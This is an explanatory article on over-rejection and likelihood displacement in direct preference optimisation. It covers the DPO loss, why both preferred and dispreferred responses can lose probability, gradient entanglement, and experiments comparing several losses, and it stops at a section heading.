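# Over-rejection in preference optimisation: how pushing down dispreferred outputs can suppress acceptable ones

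## Preference optimisation and the meaning of over-rejection

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers do this late in a chatbot's training, once the model can write and follow instructions, and it accounts for much of how the chatbot responds, including which requests it refuses.

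Preference optimisation can suppress acceptable answers as a side effect. Two answers to the same prompt usually have a good deal in common, and one network produces both, so a training step that makes the worse answer less likely can do the same to the better one. In many published training runs, the better answer finishes less likely than it started. Other answers that nobody objected to can also become less likely. "Over-rejection" is the umbrella term here for this suppression; most papers study it under narrower names, chiefly "likelihood displacement", "gradient entanglement" and the "squeezing effect".

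### How a model gives a probability to a whole answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes the prompt and everything written so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one (the conversion is a function called softmax). The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

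$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_k$ its $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks the next action.

Products like this shrink quickly as answers get longer. If every token in a 40-token answer has a probability of about 0.37, the whole answer has a probability of roughly four in a billion billion, even though it may be an ordinary reply. Researchers therefore work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the product, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Here it is about −40. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, but it can fall without limit, and each fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

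The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when one answer loses probability, at least one other must gain some.

### Imitation, comparison and where the pairs come from

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes such a model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each example. This loss depends on the absolute probability of the answer, so it falls on an example only if the model becomes more likely to produce that answer.

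SFT has no way to mark an answer as bad. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on correct solutions to grade-school maths problems and tracked how likely the model was to produce wrong ones. The wrong solutions also became more likely, and remained only slightly less likely than the correct ones. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found the same effect on two datasets of general instructions, where training only on the better answers also made the worse answers more likely. These results support making bad answers less likely during training, and the methods that did so in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments mostly outperformed pure imitation.

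Each item of preference data is a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$ of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. Many papers call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected". The labels are relative, so a dispreferred response may be dangerous or wrong, or it may be a decent answer paired with a slightly better one, and the triple doesn't show which.

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model in training. Pang and colleagues, for example, drew 30 solutions per problem from their current model and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as other models, human writers or a public dataset. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the preferred responses for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the dispreferred ones came from a Qwen model with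 0.6 billion parameters. The data for Tülu 3, an earlier open model, combined its own answers with a larger pool from other models. A single pair can also combine a human text with the model's own attempt.

On-policy answers also become less on-policy during training. If developers sample all the answers once, before training starts, each update moves the model away from them, and by the end it may hardly ever produce them.

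### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that links the quality of two answers to the chance that a judge prefers one of them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

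The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 2, the one with the higher reward has about an 88% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change it.

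In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

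The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken just after SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. The problem above has a known exact solution, in which the best model takes the reference probabilities and reweights them by reward:

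$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can do. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley-Terry looks only at differences. It cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the probabilities of two given answers under two models. This is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), for a single pair:

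$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The quantity $\beta \log\,[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ is called the implicit reward. It is zero when the model equals the reference, positive for an answer that has become more likely than under the reference, and negative for one that has become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues described the model as secretly a reward model, because training it amounts to fitting these implicit rewards to the comparisons.

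The loss multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios by $\beta$ before applying $\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Pang and colleagues chose after trying several values between 0.05 and 1, the gap has to reach 14 before the input to $\sigma$ reaches 1.4, whereas with $\beta = 1$ a gap of 1.4 is enough. A low $\beta$ therefore lets training push the two log-ratios far apart before the loss flattens out.

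DPO spread quickly because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that have used it or a variant.

### A loss that depends only on the margin

Rearranging the terms inside the square brackets makes the structure plainer:

$$M = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

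$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta M)$$

The second bracket never changes because the reference model is fixed. The first is the difference between two log-probabilities. The loss on a pair depends on the model only through $M$, the margin relative to the reference model, so raising or lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

Suppose that training starts at the reference model, that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that the two answers in a pair move like this:

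| | At the start | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred response | −40 | −52 | −12 |
| Log-probability, dispreferred response | −42 | −68 | −26 |
| Margin relative to the reference model | 0 | 14 | +14 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.220 | −0.473 |

At the start $M = 0$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Afterwards $M = -12 - (-26) = 14$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.4) \approx 0.220$. Training has clearly succeeded by this measure, yet the preferred response has become $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, times less likely. The dispreferred response has become about 196 billion times less likely, and the loss depends only on how much further it fell than the preferred one.

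If the preferred response instead rises from −40 to −38 while the dispreferred one falls from −42 to −54, the margin is again 14 and the loss again 0.220. DPO scores the two models alike, though most people would say that the second had learned what the data were meant to teach and that something had gone wrong with the first. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this under-specification, meaning that the loss specifies what should happen to the difference between the responses but not to each response. The criticism applies well beyond DPO, as most of the other losses they examined also depend on a margin of some kind.

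The factor of 163,000 can mislead. If the preferred response is 40 tokens long, a fall in log-probability from −40 to −52 means that the typical token's probability fell from 0.37 to 0.27, which is noticeable but hardly a collapse. The exact response was also very unlikely to appear even before the fall, when its probability was four in a billion billion. Users would notice changes in the many other answers that resemble it, and the log-probability of the preferred response is at best a rough guide to those changes.

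### Over-rejection, likelihood displacement and related names

The term "over-rejection" comes from machine translation. In *X-ALMA*, Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) trained a model to translate between English and 49 other languages. Preference training for translation works well only if the dispreferred translation is itself good, so the two translations in their pairs were unusually similar, often differing by a few words. A method that rejects the whole dispreferred translation therefore also rejects most of the tokens in the preferred one, and the model's style moves away from the translations it was supposed to learn from. Xu and colleagues called this over-rejection. In the wider sense, over-rejection occurs whenever an acceptable answer, on any task, loses probability because training pushed down a dispreferred one.

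Likelihood displacement is narrower and has a formal definition, due to Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Let $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ be the parameters before preference training and $\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}$ the parameters afterwards, and suppose that training worked in the sense that the loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ went down. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

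$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

that is, if the preferred responses have on average lost log-probability. The same comparison for one triple says whether displacement occurred there. When training starts at the reference model, as it normally does in DPO, the condition amounts to saying that the average implicit reward of the preferred responses has dropped below zero.

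*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes likelihood displacement slightly differently, as a simultaneous drop in the likelihood of both responses, and treats it as a form of over-optimisation. For a single pair the two descriptions agree, because if the margin has grown and the preferred response's likelihood has fallen, the dispreferred response's likelihood must have fallen further.

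Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those answers are as good as the preferred response. For example, a model that learns to prefer "Yes" to "No" might shift probability from "Yes" to "yes", which would make no difference to users. They call displacement catastrophic if the answers that gain probability are substantially worse. In one of their experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes", which means the opposite of both. Some cases fit neither label, because an answer can be somewhat worse than the preferred response without being substantially worse. Classifying answers also requires judging their meaning, which can't be done from probabilities alone.

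Over-rejection and likelihood displacement can each occur without the other. Benign displacement does not harm the user, even though the responses in the training data become less probable. A model might also raise the probability of the preferred response in each pair while suppressing a dozen equally good phrasings that are not in the dataset. This would be over-rejection, but it would not meet the definition of likelihood displacement.

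Most of the remaining terms describe mechanisms. Yuan and colleagues use "gradient entanglement" to mean that a training step on one answer of a pair also changes the probability of the other, sometimes raising it. The squeezing effect is the shift of probability to the output that was already most likely when training pushes down an unlikely one. Lambert uses "preference displacement", and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses "absolute drift", for a fall in the probability of both responses while the margin between them grows. Over-refusal, despite its similar name, means that a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

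### The first reports

Pal and colleagues described the fall in the probability of preferred responses early in 2024, in DPO runs on pairs that differed by only a few edits. Several groups reported it that April. *From r to Q* (2024), which credits Pal and colleagues with the observation, showed it in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT, the implicit rewards of both responses fell under DPO while the margin between them widened. Without SFT, the rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero. Pang and colleagues found that correct maths solutions lost log-probability under plain DPO, especially after SFT on those same solutions. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) reported the same pattern on reasoning data. It also found that the implicit rewards of preferred responses kept rising under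 two related methods, KTO and NCA, and that both produced better models than DPO.

Also in April, Tajwar and colleagues reported that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of dispreferred ones, as DPO is meant to do. Their 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on a different dataset, lowered the probability of both, as others had found. They attributed the difference to the Mistral model's larger capacity and to its training data, in which the two responses came from models of unequal ability and had less in common. Because the two runs differed in both model and dataset, they don't show which mattered more.

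Razin and colleagues named the effect "likelihood displacement" later that year. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists it as a critical issue for DPO-type methods, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats the warning that both responses may lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction. Lambert counts this joint fall among the core issues of DPO and suspects that it helps explain why methods that keep sampling fresh answers can do better, but he writes that its exact impact "is not well known".

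## Why the training loss allows both answers to become less likely

### What the loss leaves open at its optimum

DPO constrains only the difference between two log-probabilities, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the preferred responses are likely. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can minimise the DPO loss while almost never producing any of the preferred responses in its training data.

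Their argument starts from the data. Most preference datasets contain one judgement per pair, so as far as the data go, the preferred response wins every time. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer wins with probability 1 only if its reward exceeds the other's by an infinite amount. DPO writes rewards as log-ratios of probabilities, so an infinite reward gap means that

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} \to \infty$$

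The training loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the dispreferred answer's probability grows. Because the preferred answer's probability can't exceed 1, the ratio can grow without limit only if the dispreferred answer's probability goes to zero. The preferred answer's probability only has to stay above zero, so it can fall too.

Fisch and colleagues prove this for a dataset in which no response occurs in more than one pair, so that no preferred response is a dispreferred one elsewhere, and for a model with a separate parameter for every response. The policies that minimise the loss are then exactly those that put all their probability outside the set of dispreferred responses and leave each preferred response with some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can go to text that never appeared in the data. Here is a made-up case with one pair and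 $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.99 | $10^{-40}$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Model B | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-50}$ | almost 1 | 0.0001 |

Model A has learned to give the preferred response and Model B gives it only once in ten billion attempts, but their training losses are equally low.

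The parameter $\beta$ does not prevent this, even though it sets the penalty for leaving the reference model in RLHF. There the penalty competes with finite rewards, but here the data imply an infinite reward gap, which no finite penalty can offset. According to Fisch and colleagues, $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate policy, but the policy still ends up there. They describe the result as an odd kind of overfitting. An overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too closely, whereas this one has learned to produce almost nothing like the preferred examples.

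The theorem assumes a separate parameter for each response, which no real network has. Fisch and colleagues reply that this assumption is closer to practice than it looks, because networks have billions of parameters and datasets have one or a few judgements per prompt. This is a fair point about capacity, but the theorem shows that Models A and B minimise the loss equally well, so which one a training run moves towards depends on the path it takes. Most runs stop long before either extreme.

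The loss also does little to reverse a fall in both likelihoods once the margin is wide. The size of each DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta M)$, where $M$ is the margin relative to the reference model. This weight starts at 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, it drops to about 0.2 at a margin of 14 and to 0.0025 at a margin of 60, whatever the two log-probabilities are by then. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. After pretraining and SFT, both responses in a pair are far more likely than meaningless text, so their likelihoods can fall a long way. Guo and colleagues suggest that ordinary forgetting during training tends to lower them, and that nothing then raises them again because the margin is already large enough.

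One explanation is that DPO computes only part of a regulariser that ties the whole distribution to the reference model. Averaged over all pairs of possible responses, the DPO loss would split into this regulariser and a term that raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often it beats the others. With the full regulariser, all unlabelled responses at any optimum have the same ratio of trained to reference probability, while preferred responses have a higher ratio and dispreferred ones a lower ratio. Ordinary DPO evaluates the regulariser only on the labelled pairs, where it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it doesn't fix their probabilities relative to all other responses.

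### A model small enough to work by hand

Fisch and colleagues also analysed a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently from the same distribution and so ignores word order. It is a poor model of language, but researchers can follow gradient descent on it exactly.

Take a vocabulary of four words, "good", "bad", "clear" and "answer", all equally likely at first. The preferred response is "good clear answer" and the dispreferred one is "bad clear answer". Both contain "clear" and "answer" once, so these words cancel out of the margin, and each DPO step raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount. At the start, every three-word sequence has a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. Once the score of "good" has risen by 3 and that of "bad" has fallen by 3, the picture is this:

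| Sequence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "good clear answer" (preferred) | 1.6% | 0.19% |
| "bad clear answer" (dispreferred) | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| "good good good" | 1.6% | 75% |

The scores of "clear" and "answer" never changed, but both words became less likely because "good" took up more of the probability. The preferred response needs all three words, so it eventually becomes less likely too. Its probability rises slightly at first, and is 2.1% when the scores have moved by only 1. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on this probability never rises during training, and that the probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. If the two responses had no words in common, all three preferred words would gain equally, and "good clear answer" would stay as likely as "good good good".

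This makes it hard to avoid the problem by stopping training early. A dataset usually mixes similar and dissimilar pairs, and the preferred answers in the similar pairs may start to become less likely before the model has learned much from the dissimilar ones.

### Why lowering the dispreferred response is the easier route

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the dispreferred response dominates the loss because the loss uses log probabilities. They plotted the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 (preferred) and 0.1 (dispreferred). Raising the preferred probability from 0.4 to 1 multiplies it by 2.5, and it can go no higher. Cutting the dispreferred probability from 0.1 to 0.04 widens the margin by the same amount, as does cutting it again to 0.016, and this can be repeated without limit. In their plot, the loss is lowest wherever the dispreferred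 probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the preferred one.

The derivatives have the same asymmetry. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to a probability $\pi$ is $1/\pi$. At the reference probabilities, this is 2.5 for the preferred response and 10 for the dispreferred one. It rises to 100 when the dispreferred response's probability drops to 0.01. Cho and colleagues conclude that updates become unstable as the dispreferred probability approaches zero.

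The logarithm gets steeper as a probability shrinks, but training adjusts the network's parameters, not the probabilities themselves. In a softmax, a probability also becomes less sensitive to its own score as it shrinks. These two effects cancel, so the derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to that score is $1 - \pi$, which never exceeds 1. The logarithm therefore explains well why the loss can always fall further as the dispreferred response becomes less likely, but it explains less well why a particular update should also make the preferred response less likely.

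Cho and colleagues saw both answers become less likely under DPO when they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The log-probability of the dispreferred answer fell more sharply than that of the preferred one. Under two modified losses, DPO-Positive and their own Bounded-DPO, the preferred answer's log-probability rose. Developers normally use far fewer than 100 passes, so the experiment is better evidence of what DPO does in prolonged training than of what it does in an ordinary run.

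### Gradient entanglement

To see what one update does to each response, one has to look at gradients. The gradient of a log-probability is a list with one number per parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. Write $g_+$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ and $g_-$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. The gradient of the DPO loss on a single pair is

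$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore moves the parameters by $C\,(g_+ - g_-)$, where $C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$ is positive. When the parameters move a little, a log-probability changes by approximately the inner product of its gradient with the move (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). This gives the two equations that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement:

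$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_+\|^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \|g_-\|^2\right)$$

Here $\|g\|^2$, the squared norm, is the inner product of a gradient with itself. This term makes the preferred response more likely, while a positive inner product between its gradient and the dispreferred response's gradient makes it less likely. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equations for continuous training and calls the two terms self-reinforcement and coupling drag. If the inner product between the two gradients were zero, the responses would move independently, with the preferred one becoming more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

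Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\,\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$. A squared norm can't be negative, so to this approximation every step widens the margin or leaves it unchanged, and the loss falls as it should. But the preferred response becomes more likely only if $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle < \|g_+\|^2$, and the dispreferred response becomes less likely only if $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle < \|g_-\|^2$. Three outcomes are possible, shown here with $C = 1$:

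| Outcome | $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_-\rVert^2$ | $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ | Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Preferred rises, dispreferred falls | 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| Both rise | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The top two rows differ only in the inner product. When it is 5, it exceeds the preferred response's squared norm of 4, so both responses become less likely. When it is 2, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as DPO intends, and the margin grows three times as fast as in the first row. A fourth outcome, in which the preferred response falls while the dispreferred one rises, can't occur because the margin would then shrink.

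The preferred response becomes less likely only when the two gradients have a large overlap and the dispreferred response has the larger gradient. If both gradients have the same norm, their inner product can't exceed the squared norm of either, so neither response moves the wrong way. Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred response often does have the larger gradient in practice, which would explain why both responses so often become less likely together. The softmax partly explains this difference in size. A token's log-probability is more sensitive to its own score when the token is unlikely, so a response with more unlikely tokens tends to have a larger gradient. Training keeps making the dispreferred response less likely, which tends to increase its gradient.

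Chen and colleagues turn the condition into a range of acceptable weights. DPO multiplies both gradients by the same factor. Suppose instead that a loss weights the preferred gradient $r$ times as heavily as the dispreferred one. With a positive inner product, the two responses move in the intended directions if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|}$$

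where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the gradients, their inner product divided by both norms. In the top row of the table, $\rho$ is 5/6 and the range runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's value of 1 lies below it. In the second row $\rho$ is 1/3 and the range runs from 0.5 to 4.5, so equal weights are fine. As the gradients become more alike the range narrows, and at $\rho = 1$ a single value of $r$ remains. In the fine-tuning runs that Chen and colleagues examined, which covered models with up to 7 billion parameters, the similarity was typically positive but below 1.

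The same reasoning applies to a response outside the pair. If its gradient is $g_z$, its log-probability changes by about $C\,(\langle g_z, g_+\rangle - \langle g_z, g_-\rangle)$. An acceptable answer will therefore become less likely if its gradient has a larger inner product with the dispreferred response's gradient than with the preferred one's, even though no one labelled it as dispreferred. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the conditions for probabilities instead of log-probabilities. That multiplies each change by the response's current probability, so the probability of an already very unlikely response barely changes in absolute terms, however far its log-probability falls.

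These equations describe a small step on one pair. Real training averages over batches of pairs, and each pair also changes the likelihood of the responses in all the others. The usual optimisers also rescale the update separately for each parameter. Chen and colleagues therefore use the equations to predict the direction of change, not its exact course.

### Why shared wording raises the overlap

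Gradients overlap when two responses depend on the parameters in similar ways, and one obvious reason is that the responses share text. Pal and colleagues linked the falling likelihood of preferred responses to edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. Yuan and colleagues later adopted their main assumption and worked out what happens token by token.

The simplest case has no shared text. Suppose that each response is a single token, that training adjusts only the last layer of the network, and that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over $M_0$ tokens, including both responses. If $h$ is the list of internal values that the last layer receives, then

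$$\langle g_+, g_-\rangle = -\frac{1}{M_0}\|h\|^2, \qquad \|g_+\|^2 = \|g_-\|^2 = \frac{M_0-1}{M_0}\|h\|^2$$

The inner product is negative, so the preferred token rises and the dispreferred token falls by the same amount. Different tokens in the same position share a fixed total probability, so raising one helps to lower the other.

The two responses may differ in only one token in the middle, as in "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". Yuan and colleagues find a different effect before, at and after that token.

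At each position before the differing token, both responses have the same context and the same next token. The two gradients for that token are therefore identical and cancel in $g_+ - g_-$, so these shared tokens contribute nothing to the update. In a model where each position has its own adjustable scores, their probabilities don't change. In a model whose positions share a last layer, the update from the differing token can still change their probabilities, making both responses more likely or both less likely. The longer the shared opening, the more likely this is to outweigh the intended effect.

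The preferred response gains probability at the token where the two responses differ. If the model gives probability $p_+$ to the preferred token and $p_-$ to the dispreferred one, the preferred token's log-probability changes by $1 + p_- - p_+$ (in units of the step size), which is never negative.

After the token where they differ, the two responses contain the same tokens again, but in different contexts. The update pushes the probability of each shared token up as part of the preferred response and down as part of the dispreferred one. Which push is stronger depends on the probability the model already gives the token, because the gradient of a log-probability is small when that probability is close to 1. Pal and colleagues assumed that the model gives a shared token a higher probability after the preferred context than after the dispreferred one, and gives every alternative token a lower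 probability. Under that assumption, the downward push is stronger, and the preferred response loses log-probability at every shared token after the difference.

For example, suppose $p_+ = 0.5$ and $p_- = 0.3$ at the differing token, so that the preferred response gains 0.8 there. Suppose also that each later shared token has a probability of 0.8 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the dispreferred one, with two alternatives splitting the remainder equally. The preferred response then loses 0.06 per shared token. One or two of these tokens hardly matter, but after 14 the total loss exceeds the gain. The dispreferred response loses 0.12 per shared token, so the margin keeps growing.

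The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that an update to the scores at a given position acts equally on both contexts, but a real network shares its parameters less completely. The second is that the model is more confident after the preferred context. If it is more confident after the dispreferred one, the sign can reverse. This second assumption seems most plausible after SFT on the preferred responses, which trains the model on those continuations. That would fit the larger falls that Pang and colleagues saw after such SFT.

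Near-identical pairs are common in some applications. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract information from text as JSON, a data format full of brackets and field names. They made dispreferred outputs from correct ones by changing a label or a link, or by adding or removing a record. They argue that DPO spreads much of its update over formatting tokens that don't matter, and that the margin for the whole output can grow while a correct but uncertain label becomes less likely. This is consistent with the result that the differing token becomes more likely, because that result covers only pairs with one such token. When several tokens differ, gains on some can outweigh a loss on another.

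### The sentiment experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested the token-level account on GPT-2 small, using tweets that were either positive or negative. The preferred response named the correct sentiment and the dispreferred response named the opposite one. After SFT, they trained the model with DPO on four versions of the data, which differed only in how much wording surrounded the sentiment:

| Format | Preferred response to a positive tweet | What they observed |
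|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive" | The preferred log-probability rose, and the gradient similarity soon became negative |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment" | The preferred log-probability fell, and the similarity was positive |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | The preferred log-probability fell further, and the similarity was higher |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" | The similarity was negative between "positive" and "negative", and close to 1 for some of the shared words |

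This ordering matches the theory's prediction. With the task and model unchanged, adding words that carry no information about the sentiment was enough to turn a rise in likelihood into a fall.

The exact threshold predicted the results less well. In both suffix formats, the inner product stayed below the squared norm of the preferred gradient, so the one-step equation predicts that the preferred response should have become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose here. The design of the data may also have contributed, because the model saw only two different responses in each format, each preferred for some tweets and dispreferred for others. Every update on one tweet therefore also affected the same two responses for the other tweets, an effect that the equations for a single pair leave out.

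Shared text can't be the only cause, either. Razin and colleagues trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. There was no shared wording or second example to interfere, yet the probability of the preferred token fell during training, by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point. This is consistent with the single-token theorem, which assumes that everything below the last layer is frozen and that probability is evenly spread at the start. These models were trained in full and strongly favoured the preferred token from the start. Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to the geometry of the model's internal representations, in which two different words can lie close together. On this account, shared wording is one of several ways two responses can be alike.

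### Training curves for ten losses

Many other losses have been proposed since DPO, and most of them fit the same analysis. Let a loss multiply $g_+$ by $d_+$ and $g_-$ by $d_-$, where DPO has $d_+ = d_-$. For positive weights, the conditions become

$$\langle g_+, g_-\rangle \le \frac{d_+}{d_-}\|g_+\|^2 \quad \text{(preferred does not fall)}, \qquad \langle g_+, g_-\rangle \le \frac{d_-}{d_+}\|g_-\|^2 \quad \text{(dispreferred does not rise)}$$

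Increasing $d_+/d_-$ makes it easier to protect the preferred response and harder to suppress the dispreferred one. No choice of weights relaxes both conditions.

Yuan and colleagues compared the losses on TL;DR, a dataset of human judgements about summaries of Reddit posts. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one pass over the data and tracked the log-probabilities on held-out examples. Their results for Mistral 7B fall into groups that match the weights:

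| Losses | How they differ from DPO | Ratio $d_+/d_-$ | Log-probabilities during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO | R-DPO adds a correction for length | 1 | Both tended to fall |
| SimPO, IPO | They compare averages per token | Length of dispreferred response divided by length of preferred | Both averages fell |
| SPPO | It sets a separate target for each response | Above 1 | Preferred rose, dispreferred fell |
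| CPO, DPO-Positive, RRHF, SLiC-HF | They add a term that supports the preferred response directly | Raised by the added term | Preferred rose |

KTO, the tenth loss in the analysis, weights the two responses using settings that developers tune for each task, so the conditions don't yield a general prediction for it.

The experiment used one setting per loss on a single task, so it can't show which loss makes the best summaries. It does show that both responses can become less likely without any extra SFT on the preference data, and that this isn't confined to the training examples. It also separates the effect of averaging over tokens from the effect of depending only on a margin. Averaging changes how length enters the margin, but SimPO and IPO still depend only on a margin, and their curves fell like DPO's. The preferred response's log-probability rose only under the losses that also depend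 on it directly.

Chen and colleagues found that CPO often weighted the preferred response so heavily that both responses became more likely. This may be acceptable for summaries, since the dispreferred summary is often decent too. But Yuan and colleagues point out that it is a serious failure in safety training, where the dispreferred response may be one the model should never give.

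## Where the lost probability goes

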